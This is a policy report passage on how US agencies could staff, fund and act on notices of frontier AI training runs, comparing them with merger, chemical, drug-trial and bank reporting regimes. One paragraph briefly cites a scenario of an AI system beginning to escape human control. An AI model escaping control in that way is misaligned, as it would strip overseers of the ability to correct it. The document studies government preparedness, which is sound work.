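*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* estimates that an office to sort reports would cost $8 million a year, based on the budget of a CISA program for managing software flaws. Of that, $6 million would pay for 15 people at $400,000 each. The rest would cover systems for receiving and sharing reports ($1.5 million), outreach such as meetings with other agencies ($300,000), and training ($200,000).

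The expected volume of 100 to 1,000 reports a year is a rough guess. Most would come from five to ten companies that test their models about once a quarter for several dangerous capabilities. If ten companies each reported on five capabilities every quarter, the office would get 200 reports a year. Company employees and outside researchers could send many more, but some of those would be less credible. The proposal suggests giving known experts an electronic signature so that their reports go to the front of the queue.

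Fifteen people who each work 220 days a year have 3,300 working days between them. That allows 33 days per report if 100 arrive in a year, and a little over three days if 1,000 do. In three days an official could check whether a report concerns biology or computer security and send it to the right agency, but repeating the developer's tests would take longer.

An office that handled only notices of training runs could be smaller. BIS expected at most 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024, so it would have received at most 60 quarterly reports a year. But if the office had to answer urgent calls at any hour, it would need at least five people to staff one desk around the clock.

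The $8 million is about half of CAISI's budget for 2026, 4 percent of BIS's for 2025 and less than a third of 1 percent of CISA's. BIS or CISA could probably fund the office more easily than CAISI could, but would still have to find 15 people who understand advanced AI. The estimate also excludes the staff that agencies receiving the office's reports would need to act on them, who would probably cost more than the office itself.

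### Hiring takes longer than many runs

Even the faster federal hiring routes routinely take three to six months, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues of how to bring outside experts into government during an AI crisis. A clearance for secret information usually takes several more months, and one for the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to over a year.

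In the earlier time budget, notice at the start of the short run came 89 days before the model's release. An agency that began hiring that day would get its new expert around day 91 at best, just after the release. For the long run, notice came 205 days before release. If hiring and a six-month top-level clearance started together, the expert could begin classified work about three weeks before release. If the clearance started only after a three-month hiring process, the expert would begin that work more than two months after release.

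The study's co-authors, who include lawyers from the Institute for Law & AI, single out three promising ways to bring in outsiders, each with a drawback:

- **Loans from other institutions.** Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or nonprofit can lend someone to an agency and share the cost. Companies can't take part, which excludes the developers' own staff.
- **Consultants.** An agency can appoint experts from private companies, but they may not do work that its regular employees already do.
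- **Schedule A.** This exception to normal hiring rules allows a wider range of work, but the agency can't share the cost with the person's employer.

Pay is another obstacle. The top step of the main federal pay scale paid $195,200 in Washington in 2025, and the Institute for Progress thinks CAISI would have to offer senior researchers more. CAISI can do so through special pay categories for scientists and senior experts.

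A researcher may also hold shares or options in an AI company. Conflict-of-interest rules could require that person to sell them or stay out of certain work, which is a lot to ask for a three-month job. The rules are justified because an engineer with shares in one developer shouldn't judge a rival's unreleased model, but they also exclude many of the people who know most about such models.

Clearance rules exclude the many AI experts who aren't US citizens, and past drug use can disqualify others or put them off applying. Hiring managers also often lack the technical knowledge to tell a good candidate from a poor one.

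O'Brien and colleagues make six recommendations:

1. Agencies should list the AI security experts they already have, including their clearances.
2. The government should set up a reserve corps whose members have clearances and train together before a crisis.
3. Agencies should sign contracts in advance with outside organizations, so that experts are on call.
4. Congress or the government's personnel office should create a hiring route for AI security experts.
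5. Agencies should be able to speed up clearances during a crisis, for example with more temporary ones.
6. Congress should pay for recruiters who understand AI.

Of these, only the reserve might be enough by itself, according to the study. Agencies could start on the inventory much sooner than the reserve, and it could save weeks if it found a specialist with a security clearance in another department.

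These changes have some support on the political right. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) was published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Mahmood also blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules on selling shares, and proposes a hiring route for "Highly Qualified AI Experts" and a part-time reserve.

### Remedies tried in 2026

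In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued in June, the White House told the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The White House also told agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers.

The office had until October 3 to "initiate efforts" on the reserve. It could meet that deadline with a plan and no members, because the public text sets no size, budget or date for the reserve to be ready. The text also doesn't say whether members would get clearances in advance. If they didn't, an agency would have to wait months before these volunteers could do classified work.

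A second program, Tech Force, has placed technology specialists in temporary jobs at federal agencies since 2025. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the June executive order directed the Office of Personnel Management to expand its cybersecurity hiring. That should help most with cybersecurity risk, which the order covers, because the instruction doesn't include biological or chemical specialists. Horizon, which wrote the guide to government jobs, started a separate fellowship in June to move AI and policy specialists into federal offices quickly.

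Americans for Responsible Innovation sees the reserve as an implicit admission that the government can't permanently employ everyone it would need in a crisis. O'Brien and colleagues agree that a large permanent staff would be too expensive and add that people working at AI companies usually have the most current knowledge.

A reserve of people to call up makes sense for emergencies, but notices of training runs would arrive every few weeks, and most would be routine. An agency can't call up reservists each time. It needs a few permanent employees who remember the last notice, know whom to contact at each company, and can recognize when a new notice is unusual enough to justify outside help.

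### Is there a written procedure?

The classified framework that officials finished in August may set out who reviews a model with strong cyber capabilities, but outsiders can't check whether it does. A compute provider's report would not start that review.

NSPM-11 might also contain a procedure. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures of AI systems, attacks on them and data leaks. The public text never uses the term again. A classified annex that was due in early September may use it, but the definition fits a malfunction in an agency's own AI system better than the start of a company's training run.

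The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI emergencies, argues that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan governs what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Since the August framework, that second claim may be too broad for cyber risks. No public evidence contradicts it for biological risks or for a notice of training alone.

A useful plan could be short. *AI Emergency Preparedness* suggests flowcharts, contact details for officials at AI companies and compute providers, and predefined triggers for activating the plan. It cites the Transportation Department's emergency guidebook as a model. For a training notice, a trigger might be a run ten times larger than the developer's last one, or a customer whose owners nobody can identify.

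A plan also has to match the agency's legal powers. In the study's scenario of an AI system starting to escape human control, the government would stop its development, secure the weights and bring experts together within 48 hours. Officials could convene the experts at once, but without a clear legal power to stop a domestic run, they might have to rely on the developer to agree. It would be better for lawyers to work out what the agency can legally do before an emergency.

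### Which gaps have closed since 2024?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines three scenarios: a loss of control, the theft of a powerful model's weights, and the use of an open-weight model to make biological weapons. It considers whether officials would learn of the danger, pass the warning upward and respond in time. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, covers similar topics but focuses more on changing policy quickly without overregulating.

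| Gap | Found by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior officials may not recognize an AI threat | *AI Emergency Preparedness* | Mostly closed for cyber risks |
| Agencies' responsibilities are unclear | Both | Partly closed for cyber risks |
| Developers may not report what they find | Both | Open, apart from voluntary arrangements and state laws |
| CAISI lacks the money and standing to lead | CNAS | Open |
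| No plans for particular emergencies | Both | Unclear, because the main documents are secret |
| Too few exercises | Both | Open for training notices |

The biggest change is that senior officials now pay attention. In 2024 a junior official might have struggled to persuade a superior that a model's abilities were a security matter. By April 2026 the Treasury secretary was questioning company heads about them. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI work and the task force that has a 120-day deadline. A warning that reaches Clayton is unlikely to be dismissed as science fiction, but someone still has to bring it to him.

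CNAS recommended that CAISI lead on AI risks across the government, with a working group under the National Security Council and the White House science office. The administration's June order instead gave the NSA's director the main decision on cyber capabilities and left the council without a role, though the national security adviser reviews some of the work under NSPM-11. This is clearer than having nobody in charge, but it is still not obvious who would handle a compute provider's report or a developer's warning about biology.

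CAISI's agreements with five developers have improved the government's access to information, but the federal duty to report ended in January 2025. Before then, *AI Emergency Preparedness* had pointed out that the duty didn't cover alarming abilities a company noticed by chance during training, outside a formal safety test. The study proposed regular interviews with developers' employees, a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, and government inspectors inside the companies, like those at US nuclear plants. No federal rule requires developers to accept such inspectors.

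### Exercises

The best-known federal exercises on AI dealt with cyberattacks. In June 2024 CISA held a four-hour tabletop exercise in which more than 50 experts from agencies and companies talked through an imaginary attack on a system that used AI. CISA ran a second exercise that September and drew on both for a January 2025 playbook, which covers what companies should include when they report such an attack and how CISA can share the information.

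The playbook suggests that the exercises showed a need to agree on basics such as what to report and to whom. It is some progress toward the links between agencies and companies that CNAS also called for in late 2025. But the exercises started with an attack, so everyone knew something had gone wrong. A training notice doesn't show that anything is wrong, and the hard part is deciding whether it deserves attention.

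Mythos Preview gave the government an unplanned test in April 2026. Senior people reacted within days, which is encouraging, but the Institute for Progress describes the White House's task force as hastily assembled. A rehearsal might have exposed the gap that left CISA without access to the model. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that members of Congress were criticizing the administration's approach to AI as "ad-hoc" in August.

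CNAS recommends regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, and a review after each real incident. A drill for training notices would cost little. Late on a Friday, an agency could send itself a made-up report that an unknown company had rented 100,000 chips for three months. It could then record who opened the report, which offices they called, and how long it took to reach someone with the authority to decide.

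## What do other fields show about notices that nobody acts on?

Agencies act on notices most reliably when the company has to wait, the agency has a deadline, and it has money for staff to read the files. Otherwise, reports tend to collect in a database, which is more useful for investigating harm than for preventing it. Four US systems with long records illustrate the difference.

Companies planning a large merger must tell the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. Manufacturers notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, and drug developers apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before testing an experimental drug on people. Banks send suspicious activity reports to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency, when a customer's transactions look like money laundering or another crime.

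A developer's notice of a training run resembles a merger filing, because the company describes its own plans. A compute provider's report on a customer is closer to a bank's report on one of its own.

| | Mergers | New chemicals | Drug trials | Suspicious activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly volume | 2,006 deals (fiscal 2025) | 192 full notices and 242 exemption requests (fiscal 2024) | About 1,500 first applications (mid-2010s) | 4.8 million reports (fiscal 2025) |
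| Waiting period | Usually 30 days | 90 days for a full notice | 30 days | None |
| If the agency stays silent | The deal can close | The company keeps waiting | The trial can start | The report stays in the database |
| Share leading to action | 9.7% investigated; 2.1% examined in depth | 61% of completed full notices ended in restrictions | No current share; 380 holds in fiscal 2022 | No official share; a median of 4% of 2017 reports drew follow-up, in a survey of large banks |
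| Who pays | Filing fees | Taxpayers and fees | Taxpayers and industry fees | Banks pay to write the reports, taxpayers to read them |

### Deadlines and silence

Both agencies read a merger filing and, if the deal needs a closer look, agree on which agency will investigate. That agency can send a "second request" for more documents. The companies then can't close the deal until they have substantially complied and, in most cases, another 30 days have passed. If they file on March 1 and finish answering a second request on June 30, the agency has until July 30 to act.

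Officials who miss that date lose their best chance to stop the deal. Before Congress created the system in 1976, companies often merged before anyone had reviewed the effects, and courts were reluctant to break them up afterwards, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*.

The agencies took enforcement action against 18 deals that year, two of which were outside the filing system. The other 16 equal about 0.8 percent of the deals reported. Some cases ended in court, and in others the companies changed or abandoned their plans.

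A deal's size helps the agencies decide where to look. They investigated 10 of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion but only 7 of the 195 worth between $200 million and $300 million. Governments could likewise use a training run's FLOP to decide which runs to look at first, though a high figure wouldn't prove that a run is dangerous.

Before 2016, EPA made a formal finding on only about 20 percent of the notices it received for new chemicals and "dropped" the rest, which let those chemicals go to market. Congress then required EPA to make a finding on every notice before the chemical can be sold. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, this increased the agency's work about fivefold.

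In fiscal 2024, EPA finished reviewing 216 full notices. It allowed 40 of the chemicals without restrictions and 132 with restrictions, and it blocked ten, at least until more information was available. Companies withdrew the other 34 notices. A court later threw out nine of the ten orders blocking a chemical.

Officials who are required to decide on each notice can still decide very differently under the same law. EPA allowed 66 percent of completed notices without restrictions in fiscal 2019 and 19 percent in 2024. The mix of chemicals may have differed, but a change that large suggests that policy mattered too.

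EPA also misses its deadlines. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, found in 2023 that EPA typically finished its reviews within 90 days less than 10 percent of the time. In an undated count by the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, 416 of 453 chemicals under review were past the deadline, and 307 had been under review for more than a year. Some of the delay comes from companies. Of the 427 full notices open on April 1, 2025, 136 were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order.

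If merger reviewers run out of time, the deal can go ahead and the public bears the risk that it is harmful, whereas a manufacturer has to keep waiting if EPA runs out of time. Requiring an answer before a frontier training run could start would therefore protect the public from an inattentive agency, but a 29-day run might wait a year for permission. If companies could proceed when the agency didn't answer in time, they could plan with more confidence, but the agency would need capable staff available on the day the notice arrived.

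### The power to pause

The FDA can stop a drug trial by imposing a clinical hold. If it doesn't do so within 30 days of receiving the application, the trial can begin, but the FDA can still impose a hold later.

*Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from the National Institutes of Health, lists the grounds for a hold, including unresolved questions about the treatment's safety, the study's design or the product's quality. The FDA tries to settle the problem with the applicant before ordering a hold, unless patients are in immediate danger. The director of the division reviewing the drug normally orders the hold, and the FDA sends a detailed explanation within 30 days. While the hold lasts, no new patients can receive the treatment.

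This gives a company much more information than Anthropic had in June 2026, when, by its account, officials gave it 90 minutes and did not explain the threat. A hold can still be a mistake, but the applicant knows who imposed it and what questions to answer.

The FDA's main drug center had 380 clinical holds in fiscal 2022, 259 full and 121 partial, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline*. That was 62 percent more than in 2018. Some holds affect trials already running, so dividing 380 by the number of new applications would be misleading.

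A bank that files a suspicious activity report can still carry out the transaction and keep its fee, as BuzzFeed News pointed out after a large leak of these filings. Its sources said that nobody ever reads most of the reports.

FinCEN also runs a much smaller program that does stop stolen money. Fraud victims and their banks report a theft, and FinCEN contacts its counterparts in the country where the money went. In fiscal 2025 it handled 392 referrals covering $362.6 million, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Foreign partners froze half of that money, and victims got back $95.5 million.

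These cases are easier than most because a victim has already identified the crime. But they do show what ordinary reports lack: money that is still moving, somebody with the power to freeze it, and a contact FinCEN knows to call.

### Who pays for the readers

Merging companies paid $564.4 million in filing fees in fiscal 2025, more than the $462 million cost of the two agencies' antitrust work, which includes cases unrelated to mergers. Fees ranged from $30,000 for the smallest deals to $2.39 million for the largest, so the companies whose deals were most likely to need attention paid the most.

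A similar fee would be a small expense for an AI developer. If the $8 million coordinating office described earlier handled only 60 notices a year, a fee of about $133,000 per notice would fund it. That is about 0.03 percent of the $432 million rental in the earlier example.

The EPA and the FDA rely on both fees and money from Congress. The EPA's large backlog shows that charging a fee isn't enough if the budget doesn't keep up with the work.

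Banks bear most of the cost of suspicious activity reports. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 large banks by their trade group, the Bank Policy Institute, found that the banks employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion to comply with anti-money-laundering rules. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million automated alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4 percent of the reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement.

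The institute wants the rules changed, and its measure misses cases in which an investigator used a report without contacting the bank. But the government doesn't have a better figure. GAO found in 2022 that the Justice Department's first annual statistics on bank reports left out two agencies that track some of their uses of these reports.

Volume is part of the problem. Officials would need about 450 full-time people to spend ten minutes reading each of the 4.8 million reports filed in fiscal 2025. One person could read sixty notices of training runs in ten hours at that pace, or study them carefully in a few weeks, so volume would not explain an agency's failure to read them.

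The number of notices could grow if the threshold stayed fixed. In 1972, the Treasury set the threshold for banks' reports of cash transactions at $10,000. GAO calculated in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 percent each year since 2014. Treasury leaders were discussing the thresholds in July, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). The FTC, by contrast, adjusts its merger thresholds every year. A FLOP threshold would probably need changing at least as often, because training runs grow so fast.

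### Where training runs differ

Reviewers in the older fields apply legal tests. Merger officials ask whether a deal may substantially lessen competition, and EPA asks whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. Courts can settle disputes over particular cases. In 2025 the FTC lost its challenge to a merger of two makers of medical-device coatings, although the suit prompted the buyer to sell part of its business.

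Training runs have no comparable test. An official may know that a developer plans to use 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but there is no settled rule for how much danger would justify a delay, or for how to estimate that danger before the model exists. A developer can only forecast what its model will be able to do, while a chemical company can describe the molecule it wants to make.

The small number of runs also makes it harder for officials to learn from experience. Merger officials see about 2,000 deals a year and have nearly half a century of earlier cases. If there were 60 training notices a year and 2.1 percent needed an in-depth investigation, the same share as for mergers, staff would do about one a year. Nobody could tell from one or two results whether their judgment was good, and by the time they had seen ten, the technology would be quite different.

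A pause also costs more once the chips are ready. At the rental price assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would waste $144 million. A developer could avoid most of that cost by giving notice a month before the planned start, as merging companies do before they close a deal, and using the chips for other work if the review took longer.

Even then, a merger-style wait probably should not come before training. A harmful merger reduces competition once it closes, whereas the main dangers from a model usually come after training, through release, theft or careless internal use. A mandatory wait before release would be a closer equivalent and would give reviewers a finished model to examine. The 30-day access period under the June 2026 order comes at roughly the right point, but it is voluntary, and a developer can release its model without waiting for an answer.

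Companies might also move their work abroad to avoid a wait. Drug developers already run some early trials in other countries. Fierce Biotech reported that in December 2025 the FDA proposed higher fees for first-stage trials conducted outside the United States. Moving a frontier training run is harder than moving a small drug trial because few places have enough chips and power, but the risk will grow as more countries build large clusters.

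### The value of a notice

These differences don't settle whether a government should collect notices that it rarely uses. One argument is that an unused notice is worthless, since it costs money and prevents nothing. A simple formula shows how far that argument goes:

direct value = p × r × L − c

Here p is the chance that a run merits action, r is the chance that the agency acts in time, L is the loss that action would avoid, and c is the cost of preparing and handling the notice. The figures below are invented, and nobody has good estimates of p or L.

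Suppose that one run in 20 merits action (p = 0.05), that timely action on such a run would avoid a $2 billion loss, and that each notice costs $1 million. If the agency acts in time on half of the runs that merit action, each notice is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $2 billion − $1 million, or $49 million. If it acts in time on only one in 100 of them, the benefit equals the $1 million cost, so the notice has no direct value even though the danger is the same.

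Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most:

| Assumptions | Direct value per notice |
|---|---|
| Original figures, with r = 0.5 | $49 million |
| The agency acts in time in 10% of cases | $9 million |
| The agency acts in time in 1% of cases | $0 |
| One run in 1,000 merits action, with r = 0.5 | $0 |
| The agency would have acted in time in 40% of cases without the notice | $9 million |
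| As in the first row, but with a 2% chance of wrongly delaying a harmless run, at a cost of $500 million | $39.5 million |

With the original figures, each percentage point added to r is worth $1 million per notice. If 20 notices arrive a year, a one-point improvement in the agency's ability to respond is worth $20 million a year, far more than shorter forms would save. This supports spending on reviewers and procedures before asking companies for more information.

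But the result depends heavily on p. If only one run in 1,000 merits action, even an agency that responds well half the time barely covers its costs. People may disagree about the value of notices because they disagree about how dangerous the average frontier training run is.

The formula also overstates a notice's value if officials would have found out anyway. In 2026 the US government knew about Mythos Preview without a mandatory report, so a notice of its training run might have given officials only a little more time. A notice about a compute provider's unfamiliar customer could be much more valuable, because it might be the only warning.

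It also assumes that an intervention always works. In practice, defenders may repair only some of their software, or a thief may already have the weights. An agency that intervenes more often will also sometimes delay harmless models. If the agency had the same chance of a costly mistake as in the last row of the table but acted in time in only 1 percent of dangerous cases, the notice would be worth about minus $9.5 million.

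### Uses for reports that prompt no action

Investigators still find stored reports useful. According to GAO, banks and others filed more than 167 million cash reports between fiscal 2014 and 2023, and law enforcement opened only 5.4 percent of them through FinCEN's portal in those years. Yet an estimated 96 percent of the agencies with direct access used the reports between 2021 and early 2024, and 91 percent considered them important. Investigators mostly search the database for the name of someone they already suspect, and nobody knows in advance which reports will match.

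Bank filings also seldom start criminal investigations at the Internal Revenue Service, but they are often available once a case has begun. In fiscal 2025, according to FinCEN, 11.7 percent of the agency's new criminal investigations began with a bank filing, usually a suspicious activity report, while 88.6 percent involved a main suspect who appeared in at least one filing. These figures don't show that the filings made much difference. In GAO's survey, an estimated 90 percent of agencies could have used suspicious activity reports instead of the cash reports, and most of those said the work would have been about as efficient.

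Records of training runs could help with later inquiries in a similar way. If a dangerous model appeared online without a named developer, officials could check which companies had rented enough chips to train it, and when. If a foreign customer had split its work between two compute providers, officials might find the connection by comparing old reports from each. If a model's weights were stolen, the records would show which clusters had held them.

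A collection of notices can also reveal trends. FinCEN used bank reports to publish studies of fentanyl money and Chinese money-laundering networks in 2025, and it gave law enforcement and others about 540 analytical reports. With two years of notices, an AI agency could measure how quickly runs were growing, how long developers took to release a model after training, and how often their forecasts were wrong. It could use the results to set a better threshold or decide how many testers to hire.

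Staff also learn from routine notices. Someone who has read 60 of them will recognize an unusual one faster than someone who has read none. But this benefit, like the trend studies, requires someone to read the notices, which are otherwise useful only as a record.

A record loses value if the government stops maintaining it. In early 2024, FinCEN began collecting reports on who owns or controls American companies, and six federal agencies got access in a pilot. GAO found that their searches fell sharply that October and generally remained low through March 2026. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the program and a March 2025 rule that exempted about 99 percent of the entities previously required to report. An investigator has less reason to search a database when most companies are missing from it. The 2024 survey of AI developers has a similar weakness, because it covers one period and no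 regular reports followed.

### How collecting reports can do harm

A large collection of notices can make people think that someone is reviewing them. Companies have to tell EPA when they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. These reports are more urgent than notices of new products, yet EPA had to assemble a special team to clear a backlog of more than 3,000 of them, according to Mondaq's *EPA Announces Clearance of Backlog of Chemical Risk Notifications*. EPA now alerts about 65 people across the agency when new reports arrive.

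False reassurance could be worse with AI. If Congress believed that an agency was checking every frontier training run, it might see less need to pay for testing. A developer might tell customers that it had reported its model to the government, and they could easily mistake the report for approval.

Collecting too many reports can also make the useful ones harder to find. *SAR Quality Over Quantity*, a lawyer's article on Mondaq, describes bank reports that covered unusual but lawful activity and left out the information investigators needed. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that mass reporting is producing less and less of value, citing a fourth yearly fall in the share of tax investigations that began with a bank filing.

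Notices can also leak. The "FinCEN Files", which BuzzFeed News shared with more than 100 other news organizations, came from a large collection of suspicious activity reports. The public gained something from that leak because it exposed flaws in the system. But from leaked training notices, a foreign intelligence service could learn where the weights were and when they would be worth stealing. An agency that collected the location of a cluster with no plan to use it would be taking that risk without any benefit.

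Officials could also use old notices selectively. Suppose an agency files away 50 notices without comment and later, during a political dispute with one developer, finds a small error in that developer's notice. It could penalize the developer for something it had ignored in everyone else's. Clear limits on how officials may use the information would reduce this danger, as would a rule that they raise errors promptly. Without such limits, developers would have reason to say as little as possible.

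The case for collecting notices is therefore strongest when they are few and short and an official reads each one soon after it arrives. If only a tester or a security specialist could use certain details, the government can wait until one is available to ask for them.

### When no action is the right response

Most notices in a working system should lead to no further action. Merger officials did not investigate about 90 percent of eligible deals in fiscal 2025, and the FDA normally lets a trial begin without a hold. If every notice led to an intervention, the threshold for giving notice would probably be too high or the officials too quick to interfere.

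Doing nothing makes sense when the run is unremarkable or when action would probably prevent too little harm to be worthwhile. Suppose a well-known developer reports a run slightly larger than its last one. It has booked tests with CAISI, the government has recently assessed its security, and its previous model showed no alarming abilities. An official could reasonably close the file within an hour, but the same notice from a company with unknown owners would deserve more investigation.

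Officials may also have to leave a run alone because they have no lawful or useful remedy. A vague warning to hospitals about a model that doesn't exist yet would waste their time and make them less likely to heed the next one. Intelligence officers may want to keep watching a suspicious customer without alerting it.

In each case, someone should record the reason and say what would reopen the file. For the familiar developer, that might be a doubling of the planned FLOP or a surprising result in a mid-run test. A few lines would be enough for a successor to understand the decision, and an inspector general could check a sample of closed files to see whether anyone had read them.

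Other agencies can formally say that they see no need to act. EPA can find that a chemical is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. Merging companies can ask officials to end the waiting period early. Officials granted 265 of 911 such requests for deals filed in fiscal 2025, but only eight for deals filed in the previous three years combined. A developer that received a similar answer could stop holding staff and chips in reserve for a review.

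The merger agencies also publish how many filings they received, investigated and challenged, without disclosing the companies' confidential documents. An AI agency could do the same once a year. With so few developers, it might have to combine some categories to protect their secrets, but even a count of notices received, read and closed would help outsiders tell whether the agency decided not to act or never read the notices.
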